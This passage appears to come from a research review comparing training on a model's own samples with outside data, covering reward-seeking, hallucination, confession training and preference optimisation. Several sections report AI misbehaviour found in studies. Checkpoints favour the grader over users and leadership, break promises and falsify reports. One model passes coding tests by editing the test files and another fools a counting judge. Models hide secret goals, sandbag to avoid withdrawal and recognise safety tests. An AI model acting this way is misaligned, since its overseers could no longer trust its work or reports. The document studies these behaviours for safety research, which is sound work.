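They first tried the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please a particular party. It correctly identified that party in most tests, but a version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations.

The main experiment used four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Behavior changed much less across checkpoints in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests that the later checkpoints weren't simply absorbing the documents better.

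The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

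In both conditions, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the grader didn't. A test of whether the model would falsify reports gave a similar result.

Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen a model's tendency to shift toward the style its grader prefers. On short Python tasks, the average shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

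Højmark and colleagues followed a single run of one model family and tested mostly short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 had also gone through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, so such training doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. The two results could differ because of the amount of training, the tasks or how well each model absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues point out that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents need more work.

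The main experiments on reward-seeking don't include an offline-trained model for comparison, so they can't show that on-policy sampling causes it. On-policy sampling might contribute, because a model that generates its own reasoning can happen to mention the grader, score well and become more likely to reason that way again. Offline training can directly strengthen such reasoning only if the pre-collected responses already contain it. This explanation is still a conjecture, and the evidence comes from automatically checked tasks, not human preferences.

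Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, so it may grow even when simpler habits also score well. Suppose a training run has 1,000 updates. With a single environment, a habit that works only there can benefit from all 1,000. With 100 equally common environments, each such habit can benefit from only about 10, while working out what the grader rewards can still benefit from every update.

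*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a separate mathematical toy model. Even if reasoning about reward is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end, though rarer reasoning requires more variety. This complicates the earlier finding that varied data help models generalize, because the strategy that generalizes best may be to please the grader.

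Reward-seeking could also make safety tests less trustworthy. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested, and research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that this inflates measured safety. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* used five safety benchmarks to track such remarks across Olmo 3's training. They were rare in pretraining, at about 1%, increased substantially during SFT, nearly vanished during DPO and increased again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled them. Each stage started from the previous stage's model and used different data, so the drop during DPO can't be attributed to offline training itself. But anyone comparing attack success rates after DPO and after reinforcement learning should check for these remarks, since the model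 may look safer after reinforcement learning partly because it recognizes the test.

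## Does it make models more honest?

An honest model gets its facts right or says that it doesn't know, and it accurately reports its own behaviour. Training can improve one without the other, so a model that knows many facts may still hide that it cheated on a task. Most of the evidence on factual accuracy favours training on the model's own samples, though the choice of reward often matters more. For self-reporting, the most direct comparison favours training on errors from outside the model.

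### How training can teach a model to guess

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) and Kang and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on unfamiliar facts may make models hallucinate more often. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers as reasons to train on a model's own responses instead.

Suppose SFT trains a model to answer "Lisbon" when asked where an obscure poet was born, and the model has not previously learned anything about this poet. The model may memorize that one fact, but it may also learn to name a plausible city whenever it is asked where an unfamiliar poet was born. Training on a correct answer that the model generated itself is less likely to teach this, because such an answer usually reflects something the model had already learned, though it can also be a lucky guess.

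*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) measured how several kinds of training affect guessing. The researchers asked the model each training question 256 times and marked the question as unknown if every answer was wrong. Two of the SFT methods trained the model to answer "I don't know" to unknown questions. For the other questions, one trained it on the reference answers and the other on correct reasoning that the model had written itself. The table shows averages over four question-answering benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without access to documents.

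| Training | Correct, % | Wrong, % | "I don't know", % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| SFT on reference answers and "I don't know" | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| SFT on own fixed samples, including "I don't know" | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 |
| GRPO, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| GRPO, separate reward for "I don't know" | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

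As the theory predicts, SFT on reference answers made the model stop admitting ignorance and give fewer correct answers. Training the model on its own samples preserved its accuracy but did not reduce its errors. GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward used fresh samples throughout, but it still removed every "I don't know" and made wrong answers more common.

The reward explains this. If a correct answer gets 1 and anything else gets −1, a guess with probability $p$ of being right gets $2p - 1$ on average, which is never less than the −1 for saying "I don't know". Wei and colleagues' alternative gives "I don't know" a reward of 0, so guessing has the higher expected reward only when $p$ is above one half. In GRPO, a group with two wrong answers and one "I don't know" would then have advantages of about −0.7, −0.7 and +1.4. With the right-or-wrong reward, all three would get −1 and the model would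 learn nothing from the group.

Training on fresh samples therefore encourages or discourages expressions of uncertainty, depending on how the reward scores them. But GRPO can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model already generates that answer sometimes.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a more lenient reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. Wrong answers to trivia questions still fell from 65.9% to 28.9% in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, while correct ones rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. In another model, errors dropped early in training and accuracy rose substantially only later, which suggests that models learn caution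 faster than knowledge.

Caution also made the Qwen model's long answers less informative. On FactScore, which asks for biographies, the share of accurate claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, but the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The trained Qwen models declined to answer about 30% of the questions. The study shows that the reward helped, but it has no offline version for comparison, so it doesn't show whether fresh samples did.

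### Accurate answers that don't answer the question

Long answers are harder to train on because they can mix dozens of true and false claims. Chen and colleagues compared offline and online training on such answers, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wanted to teach the model to reason before answering factual questions, since existing reasoning models did badly on such questions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of false claims 10 points higher than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3.

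They measured accuracy with VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and has a language model check each one against web search results. Precision is the share of claims that the search results support. The original takes about two minutes per answer, so they built a version that takes under five seconds, fast enough to score answers during training.

All the training used text from the model itself. For SFT, the original model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and training used the most precise one. For DPO, the original model wrote ten answers to each of about 4,000 other prompts. Chen and colleagues paired the two answers with the largest difference in precision, provided that their lengths were similar. This produced 3,700 pairs of the model's own fixed samples. For GRPO, the current policy wrote four new answers to each prompt, and each answer earned

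$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B,$$

where $T$ is the number of claims, $F$ is the number of supported claims, and $B$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The main GRPO run used $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so it had no separate reward for detail.

The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The last column gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won against the original, with GPT-4o as the judge.

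| Training | Precision, % | Supported claims per answer | Wins over the original model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |

DPO raised precision by 22.8 points and the main GRPO run raised it by 23.1, so refreshing the samples made almost no difference to precision. Usefulness differed much more. GPT-4o picked the DPO model's answers over the original model's 37.8% of the time, compared with 54.4% for the GRPO model.

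However, the reward changed along with the sampling. The DPO pairs reflected precision alone, while the main GRPO run also rewarded relevance. GRPO trained only for precision, which is a closer match for DPO, won 43.5% of comparisons. So about 11 points of the 17-point gap in win rate disappeared without the relevance reward. The remaining 6 points may come from fresh samples, but the two methods also use different losses, and the first term of $R$ is not quite precision. A single true claim scores 1/2, while nine true claims out of ten score 9/11, or about 0.82, so the term encourages longer answers. A fairer comparison would use the full reward to pick the DPO pairs.

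The last row shows that a model can become more accurate but less useful. That model had the highest precision and the lowest win rate because it padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, when asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes, a model identified his profession and then gave many correct facts about immigration law in general. VeriScore can't penalize this padding because every claim is true.

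Nobody checked the answers by hand. VeriScore computed both the reward and the main test score, with a different language model for each, so some of the gain in precision may reflect VeriScore's quirks.

### When a model describes things that aren't in the picture

Models that describe images also hallucinate, for example by reporting three dogs where there are two. Developers often try to correct this by training on preference pairs in which a human or a stronger model wrote the chosen description. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* that such training can leave the model's most likely error uncorrected.

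Suppose a picture shows two dogs and the model has written "The picture shows". Its most likely next word is "three", and its second most likely is "two". A human annotator has described the picture as showing "a pair of dogs". The table shows one exaggerated training step toward the annotator's wording and one toward a correct sample from the model. The arithmetic is the same as for the squeezing effect, but with the signs reversed because training now raises a token's probability.

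| Next word | Before | After training on "a pair of dogs" | After training on "two dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| two | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| a | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Training on the annotator's wording makes "three" less likely, but still leaves it more likely than "two", the correct word the model would normally use. Training on the model's own correct answer immediately makes "two" more likely than "three". With enough training on the annotator's wording, "a" would become more likely than both, so the problem is most serious when training is brief or when the model returns to its usual phrasing.

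Yu and colleagues try to prove the stronger claim that the probability gap between the false word and any correct word other than the target never shrinks. The proof has a sign error. Its equations imply that the gap shrinks, as in the table, although with small enough steps the false word remains more probable. The proof also covers only supervised training toward a single token, whereas DPO also lowers the probability of the false description.

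Yu and colleagues' experiment is more convincing than the proof. In the first round of DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B learned to prefer dataset answers to its own hallucinated ones. For the second round, the updated model wrote five responses to each prompt. A classifier with access to the correct answer picked the one least likely to contain a hallucination as the chosen response and the one most likely to as the rejected response. The researchers left out prompts whose responses were all clean or all hallucinated. To test whether the source mattered, they then repeated the second round with dataset answers as the chosen responses. The first two columns of results come from Object HalBench, a test of image descriptions, and the last from MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions about images.

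| Training | Descriptions with a false object, % | False objects among those mentioned, % | Hallucinated answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 16.0 | 61 |
| First round | 48.7 | 14.6 | 50 |
| Second round, dataset answers chosen | 24.3 | 7.2 | 48 |
| Second round, own answers chosen | 13.7 | 3.5 | 34 |
| Second round, own answers, no filtering of prompts | 19.0 | 4.8 | 65 |

The comparison is well controlled because the rejected responses and the loss stayed the same. Using the model's own answers as the chosen responses gave better results on every measure than using the dataset answers. But the dataset answers also halved the share of descriptions with a false object, so outside answers can reduce the model's errors. The experiment didn't test pairs in which both responses come from outside.

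Without the filtering, training on the model's own samples led to more hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench than training on dataset answers, and slightly more than no training. If all five responses contain a hallucination, even the best one does, and DPO makes that response more likely. Dataset answers avoid this problem because a person or a stronger model has already checked them. The benefit of using the model's own samples therefore depends on a judge that can reject all five responses.

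*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates preference pairs without a judge by altering the picture so that the model itself produces a better and a worse answer. In one kind of pair, the chosen answer comes from a picture with an added close-up of the part the model focuses on, and the rejected answer comes from a picture with that part blurred or erased. In the other kind, the model answers with a clean picture and with a noisy one, and a decoding method strengthens the difference between the two. Training uses DPO and an extra loss that makes the chosen answer depend more on the visual details.

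They compared this method with DPO on RLHF-V, a set of model answers that people had corrected. Both methods used the same pictures and questions. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the AMBER and HallusionBench benchmarks.

| Training | AMBER, hallucinated answers, % | HallusionBench, question accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 13.9 |
| DPO on human-corrected answers | 34.5 | 16.7 |
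| P²-DPO without the extra loss | 33.1 | 23.6 |
| P²-DPO | 26.7 | 26.4 |

The full method clearly beat training on human corrections. Without the extra loss, it lost most of its lead on AMBER but kept most of it on HallusionBench. The pairs also differed in what they taught the model, since only P²-DPO's showed the effect of seeing a detail clearly. The comparison therefore shows that a model can do better without human corrections, but not how much of the gain comes from using its own words.

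Zhang and colleagues also argue that DPO learns almost nothing from a chosen response the reference model would hardly ever write, because the pair's weight approaches zero. This can't be true at the start of training, when every pair's weight is 0.5, but the weight can fall quickly afterwards, as it did with GPT-4o's answers in the safety experiments.

### Teaching a model to confess by giving it errors

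Honesty about a model's own behavior is a separate question, because a model may conceal what it did even when it could report it accurately. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) developed *self-report fine-tuning*, a form of SFT meant to make models more likely to confess. They wrote two short dialogues for each of 385 school-level questions. In one, the assistant answers correctly and confirms that the answer was true when the user asks. In the other, the assistant gives a false answer and then admits it.

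Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 dialogues, then gave it tasks with a secret goal. In one task, it had to tutor a user while getting the user to reveal an email address, and it was instructed never to disclose this goal. They used the F1 score to measure how well its answers to a direct question revealed whether it had a secret goal. The score is 1 if the answers reveal every secret goal and never report one that doesn't exist. It rose from 0 before training to 0.98 after. Under further questioning, the trained model revealed 28–100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

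An obvious drawback of the training was that it taught GPT-4.1 to give false answers half the time. On new questions like those in training, the model gave false answers 39% of the time. It was right 96% of the time when reporting whether its answers were true.

Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this problem in a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum. They reasoned that a model shouldn't have to learn new errors if it can confess to the ones it already makes. They asked GPT-4.1 each question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly 40–80% of the time. They then used SFT to train one version on confessions of wrong answers the model had given (its own fixed samples) and another on confessions of wrong answers it had never given (off-policy data). The questions and the wording of the confessions were the same for both versions.

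Training on supplied errors transferred much better. In one test, the researchers inserted a right or wrong answer as the model's own and told it to argue for the answer and conceal any mistake. They then asked whether the answer had been truthful. The version trained on supplied errors confessed 48 points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The difference was only 5 points for the version trained on its own errors, the same as for the original model. Without pressure to conceal anything, all three confessed readily.

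The gap was larger on the tutoring tasks with secret goals. The version trained on supplied errors disclosed almost every secret goal when asked directly, and it was the only version that reliably disclosed them when asked open-ended questions.

Factual accuracy showed the opposite pattern. On questions the original model could answer, the version trained on supplied errors was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the version trained on its own errors. Training the model on its own errors did little harm, whether the original model's error rate was "essentially 0%" or 9%. The post gives both figures, which could both be right if the model answered every question correctly when the researchers selected the questions but made some mistakes when they asked again.

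### Why did the model's own errors teach less?

This result is the opposite of Kumar's finding on self-correction, where training on the model's own attempts worked best. Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations.

The first possible explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to call them false would teach it to contradict itself rather than to confess. To test this, the researchers measured the model's belief in an answer by how often it gave that answer in ten attempts. They trained one version on errors it gave occasionally, with an average belief of 0.13, and another on errors it gave most of the time, with an average of 0.65. If belief were the obstacle, the first version should have disclosed secret goals more often. The two disclosed them about equally often, and both did so far less often than the version trained on supplied errors.

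The second is that the model learned only to reject whatever it had said itself. It should then have rejected its own wrong answers but not anybody else's. But both versions rejected unfamiliar wrong answers 89% of the time. The version trained on its own errors also rejected its own wrong answers more often, 47% of the time compared with 27% for the other version, even though its honesty transferred less.

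Neither test is conclusive. The first used a small sample and a single evaluation, and it can't distinguish an answer the model never gives from one it doesn't believe at all. Li and colleagues had also found that belief matters in a more extreme case, using hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. The model's honesty hardly transferred to secret goals when training made it call this answer false, but most of the transfer returned when training made it call the answer true, in line with its belief.

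Another of Li's experiments suggests a different explanation, that training on confessions has little effect unless the model first learns to say something it knows is false. When the model was trained on the confessions but not on the false answers before them, it revealed no details of its secret goals. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, which made the falsehood deliberate, restored part of the effect. Training on Chaurasia's supplied errors led GPT-4.1 to give answers it would otherwise have avoided, as its 48% error rate shows, whereas training on its own errors taught it little that was new. Admitting a secret goal is also more like admitting a deliberate falsehood than admitting an honest mistake.

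If this is right, the benefit and the drawback have the same source. The experiment with the instruction suggests a compromise, which is to show the model false answers only when someone has asked for them.

The papers by Li and colleagues and by Chaurasia and colleagues agree more than their terms suggest, because they use opposite names for nearly the same method. Li and colleagues call it "on-policy" because the trained model goes on to produce the false answers itself, while Chaurasia and colleagues call it "off-policy" because the original model would not have produced those answers.

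The evidence on secret goals is also limited because the model can confess only by disobeying its instructions. When developers' and users' instructions conflicted, self-report fine-tuning lowered GPT-4.1's compliance with the developers' instructions from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues traced this drop to the training on false answers. Some of what looks like honesty may therefore be disobedience, and the same could be true of Chaurasia and colleagues' results with supplied errors. Both studies used supervised training on one closed model, and Chaurasia and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a single random seed.

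### Rewarding confessions of real misbehavior

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning instead. After GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model reports which instructions it should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores only the confession. Admitting to cheating doesn't lower the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can increase its total reward by confessing.

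The current policy produces both the behavior and the confession, so nobody has to supply errors. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. This figure seems to be a share of all responses, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess would be higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

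OpenAI also trained a model with a judge it could fool. The task was to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they still became more honest, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

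Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that telling the truth can be the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling its tests, so trying to fool the tests earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial may also fool the judge 50% of the time, but if the model shows exactly how it cheated, the judge may accept the confession 90% of the time. Honesty then earns more reward, even though the judge is as easy to fool as the tests.

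The argument depends on denials being risky. To check a claim that nothing went wrong, the judge has to look for every possible problem in the original answer, which may be as hard as judging the answer itself. A more capable model might learn which denials succeed. Like the models that learned to please their grader, it might also confess only because it expects a reward.

Training mainly improved confessions when the model had misbehaved. Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, in which a model may deliberately do badly to avoid being withdrawn from use. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say why. Most failures to confess in OpenAI's original tests occurred when the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake.

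That pattern may reconcile the two lines of research. OpenAI's model learned from its own misbehavior, much of which consisted of shortcuts it had evidence of taking. In Chaurasia's experiment, the model's own errors were mostly honest mistakes. Learning to confess may therefore depend more on whether the model has evidence that it did something wrong than on whether the wrongdoing was its own. This is only a conjecture, because the studies also differ in their training methods, tasks and models.

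Barak and colleagues also ask whether a model confesses more accurately about its own responses than about another model's, but they have not yet tested this. A model has access to the internal computations behind its own response, including reasoning it never wrote down, but has only the text of another model's response.

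## When is data from other sources as good or better?

GPT-4.1 learned to confess better from errors supplied from outside than from its own. Outside data can also work better in ordinary preference training, most obviously when the model rarely writes a good answer itself.

### The limit on a model's own samples

Suppose a model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a judge pairs the best with the worst. If each response has a 30% chance of being good, the chance that at least one of the eight is good is $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%. If each has a 1% chance, it is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%. For the other 92% of prompts, the chosen response is only the least bad one. Reaching 94% would take about 284 samples per prompt. If the model never writes a good response, more samples won't help.

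Tajwar and colleagues found fresh samples most useful when the best responses were rare at the start, but in their length tasks every slightly shorter response counted as progress. On a hard mathematics problem, partial progress receives no reward if the reward depends only on the final answer.

### Three times as effective, or less than half

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained several models with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either responses from UltraFeedback, which come from many models, or responses from the model at the start of that round. PairRM, a preference model, labelled both kinds of pair. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent.

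| Training data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own samples | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, then own samples | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own samples, then dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own samples, then own samples | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own samples as from the dataset, while Zephyr gained 0.4 times as much. After a round on the dataset, however, Zephyr also learned far more from its own samples. It reached 33.3% when trained on the dataset first and 22.2% when trained on its own samples first. Phi-2 did better with the dataset throughout, but its differences are close to what chance could produce on a test of 805 prompts.

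Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the *preference injection* stage, the model hasn't yet learned what good responses look like and needs diverse examples. In the *preference fine-tuning* stage, it can already produce fairly good responses and needs high-quality examples to improve further. On this account, Llama-3 started in the second stage, Zephyr entered it after a round of training on the dataset, and Phi-2 stayed in the first.

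To separate the effect of diversity from that of the samples' source, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Neither set came from Zephyr. In the first round, Llama-3's responses added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's added 12.7. In a second round, after one on UltraFeedback, Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points and more UltraFeedback data added 3.0. These results support the two-stage account. But Zephyr's own samples added 12.5 points in that second round, even though Llama-3 was still slightly ahead of Zephyr on AlpacaEval, so quality doesn't explain the whole advantage of own samples.

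### Finding the boundary

Sun and colleagues propose a test for choosing the data before training. For each prompt, the preference model compares each of two responses from the model being trained with each of two from the dataset, for four comparisons in total. The test selects the dataset if its responses win more often, and the model's own samples otherwise.

The model's responses won 62% of these comparisons for the original Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, so the test picked the better source each time. (The paper's formula for this score counts the dataset's wins instead, but only counting the model's wins fits the paper's algorithm and results.) The test also worked for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, where it always picked the dataset.

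The test failed for the Zephyr model that had trained on its own samples first, which won 58% of the comparisons but then gained 8.5 points from the dataset and only 5.5 from its own samples. The failure was worse with the SLiC loss. After a round on the dataset, Llama-3 should have gained more from its own samples according to the test, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

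The test measures only whose responses the judge prefers, not how diverse they are, although diversity is what the first stage supposedly needs. By that standard, Llama-3's responses should have been much better training data for the original Zephyr than Zephyr's own, but the two worked about equally well. The test's result also depends on the dataset and the judge, so the same model can be in different stages for different datasets.

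### Different tasks, different sources

The best source may depend on the task as well as the model. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own fixed samples. They used the same prompts and reward model for both data sources, then compared win rates on four kinds of AlpacaEval prompt.

For the Instruct version, the model's own samples were better by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, while the dataset was better by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in recommendations. Li and Khashabi suggest that a model's own samples help most when answers are objectively right or wrong, and outside data when people can reasonably prefer different answers. Response length did not explain the difference. But each category contains only a fraction of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, so the differences of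 about 3 points are weak evidence.

Their proposed method, SimpleMix, takes half the pairs from each source and keeps the total number the same. It beat both sources for both models, on UltraFeedback and on a second dataset, HelpSteer2:

| Model and prompts | Dataset | Own fixed samples | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 SFT, UltraFeedback | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu 3 SFT, HelpSteer2 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
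| Llama-3.1 Instruct, UltraFeedback | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, HelpSteer2 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 6.03 points, but that figure matches only the two Tülu rows, and the average across all four is about 4.5. SimpleMix also beat HyPO, which uses fresh samples without preference labels.

Greater variety alone doesn't explain the gain. When Li and Khashabi made the model's own samples more varied by raising the temperature or asking for different answers, both quality and win rate fell. When they filtered the outside data, choosing the best responses usually worked better than choosing those most like the model's own writing. Mixing the model's own samples with only the best 40% of UltraFeedback improved the result further.

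### A few tokens from a stronger model

A strong model's responses may be better than the policy's own but very unlike them. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a compromise between quality and similarity to the policy's own responses. They first compared each model's own samples with responses from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's responses were clearly better training data for a Mistral model that had gone through little post-training, but the models' own samples were slightly better for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which had gone through much more.

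The strong model then wrote only the first 2 to 8 tokens of each response, and the policy finished it. The table shows results after DPO. "Consistency" compares the probabilities the policy gives to a response's tokens with its typical token probabilities, so a value near 1 means that the text resembles the policy's own writing.

| Gemma-2-9B trained on | Consistency | AlpacaEval, % | Arena-Hard, % |
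|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's responses | 0.54 | 65.8 | 54.6 |
| Own samples | 0.91 | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| Own continuations of Qwen's openings | 0.90 | 71.9 | 60.8 |

Responses with borrowed openings earned almost as high a reward as Qwen's complete responses, with almost no loss of consistency. This suggests a way around the sampling limit. If a better opening raised the chance of a good response from 1% to 30%, eight samples would usually include one. In the experiment, two samples per prompt with borrowed openings worked about as well as five without them.

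Wang and colleagues also lowered the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.6 for the continuations. At 0.8, the method still scored 70.6% on AlpacaEval, so the lower temperature explains only part of the gain. Tuning may explain some of the rest, since they searched for the best settings for their method but took the settings for training on the model's own samples from earlier work.

The result also depends on which model supplies the responses. Trained on responses from Athene-70B, another strong model, Gemma-2 scored 57.2% on AlpacaEval, 11 points lower than when it was trained on its own samples. It scored 70.1% when trained with Athene's openings.

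The advantage from own samples varies widely even between similar models. On AlpacaEval, it was 6.3 points for Llama-3-8B in Sun's first round and 1.2 points in Wang's experiment, while in Li and Khashabi's, Llama-3.1-8B did 0.6 points better with the dataset than with its own samples. All three used UltraFeedback prompts, but the judges, outside responses and training settings differed. These differences can evidently matter as much as the source of the samples.

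### Learning to reason from a stronger model

The sampling limit should matter most on hard problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways to teach a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason. One version learned by reinforcement learning on its own attempts for more than 10,000 steps. The other learned by SFT on 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs is called *distillation*. *Magistral* (2025), from Mistral AI, repeats the comparison with Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, and a larger teacher, Magistral Medium. All figures are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt.

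| Model and training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, own attempts | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, teacher's reasoning | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Mistral Small, own attempts | 65.8 | 95.4 | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| Mistral Small, teacher's reasoning | 65.4 | 93.2 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| Mistral Small, teacher's reasoning, then own attempts | 70.7 | 95.9 | 68.2 | 55.8 |

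In DeepSeek's experiment, the teacher's reasoning was better on every test. DeepSeek's researchers had also tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters in early experiments. It did not meaningfully improve their AIME results, and the models became repetitive as their answers grew longer. The researchers later succeeded with a different 7-billion-parameter model.

Mistral's results contradict the conclusion that small models need a teacher. Reinforcement learning alone matched distillation on AIME and beat it on MATH-500 and GPQA, though it did worse on code. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites the same results as evidence for distillation, with averages of 60.7 for distillation and 58.9 for reinforcement learning. Those averages include scores based on the most common of 64 answers. If only single attempts are counted, the averages are 54.2 and 53.8, nearly a tie.

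The two teams started from different models and used different training methods. Mistral's small model also had less to gain from its teacher, which scored 73.6% on AIME, only about 8 points above the small model trained on its own attempts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, about 33 points above its small counterpart.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) links the advantage of distillation to the sampling limit. It tests whether a model can solve a problem at least once in many attempts, and concludes that reinforcement learning stayed within what the base model could already do, while distillation added new ways of reasoning. This finding applies to the training runs in the study and isn't a permanent limit, because a policy's samples change as it trains. Mistral got its best overall results by training on the teacher's outputs first and the model's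 own attempts afterwards, the order that also worked best for Zephyr.

These experiments use SFT and automatically checked answers, so they are only indirect evidence about preference training. DPO on a teacher's reasoning may face an additional obstacle, because learning can stall early if the student would hardly ever write either response in a pair. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), which warns of this problem, proposes starting with SFT on the teacher's answers to easy questions, so that the chosen responses are already likely when DPO begins.

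### Weak examples can improve a stronger model

Outside data don't always have to come from a stronger model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) argues that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it could write itself.

In a simple demonstration, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer responses with three bold headings to responses with two. The model originally used 5.9 headings on average. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered this to 4.4, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading, because the pairs favored more headings without setting a limit. DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing.

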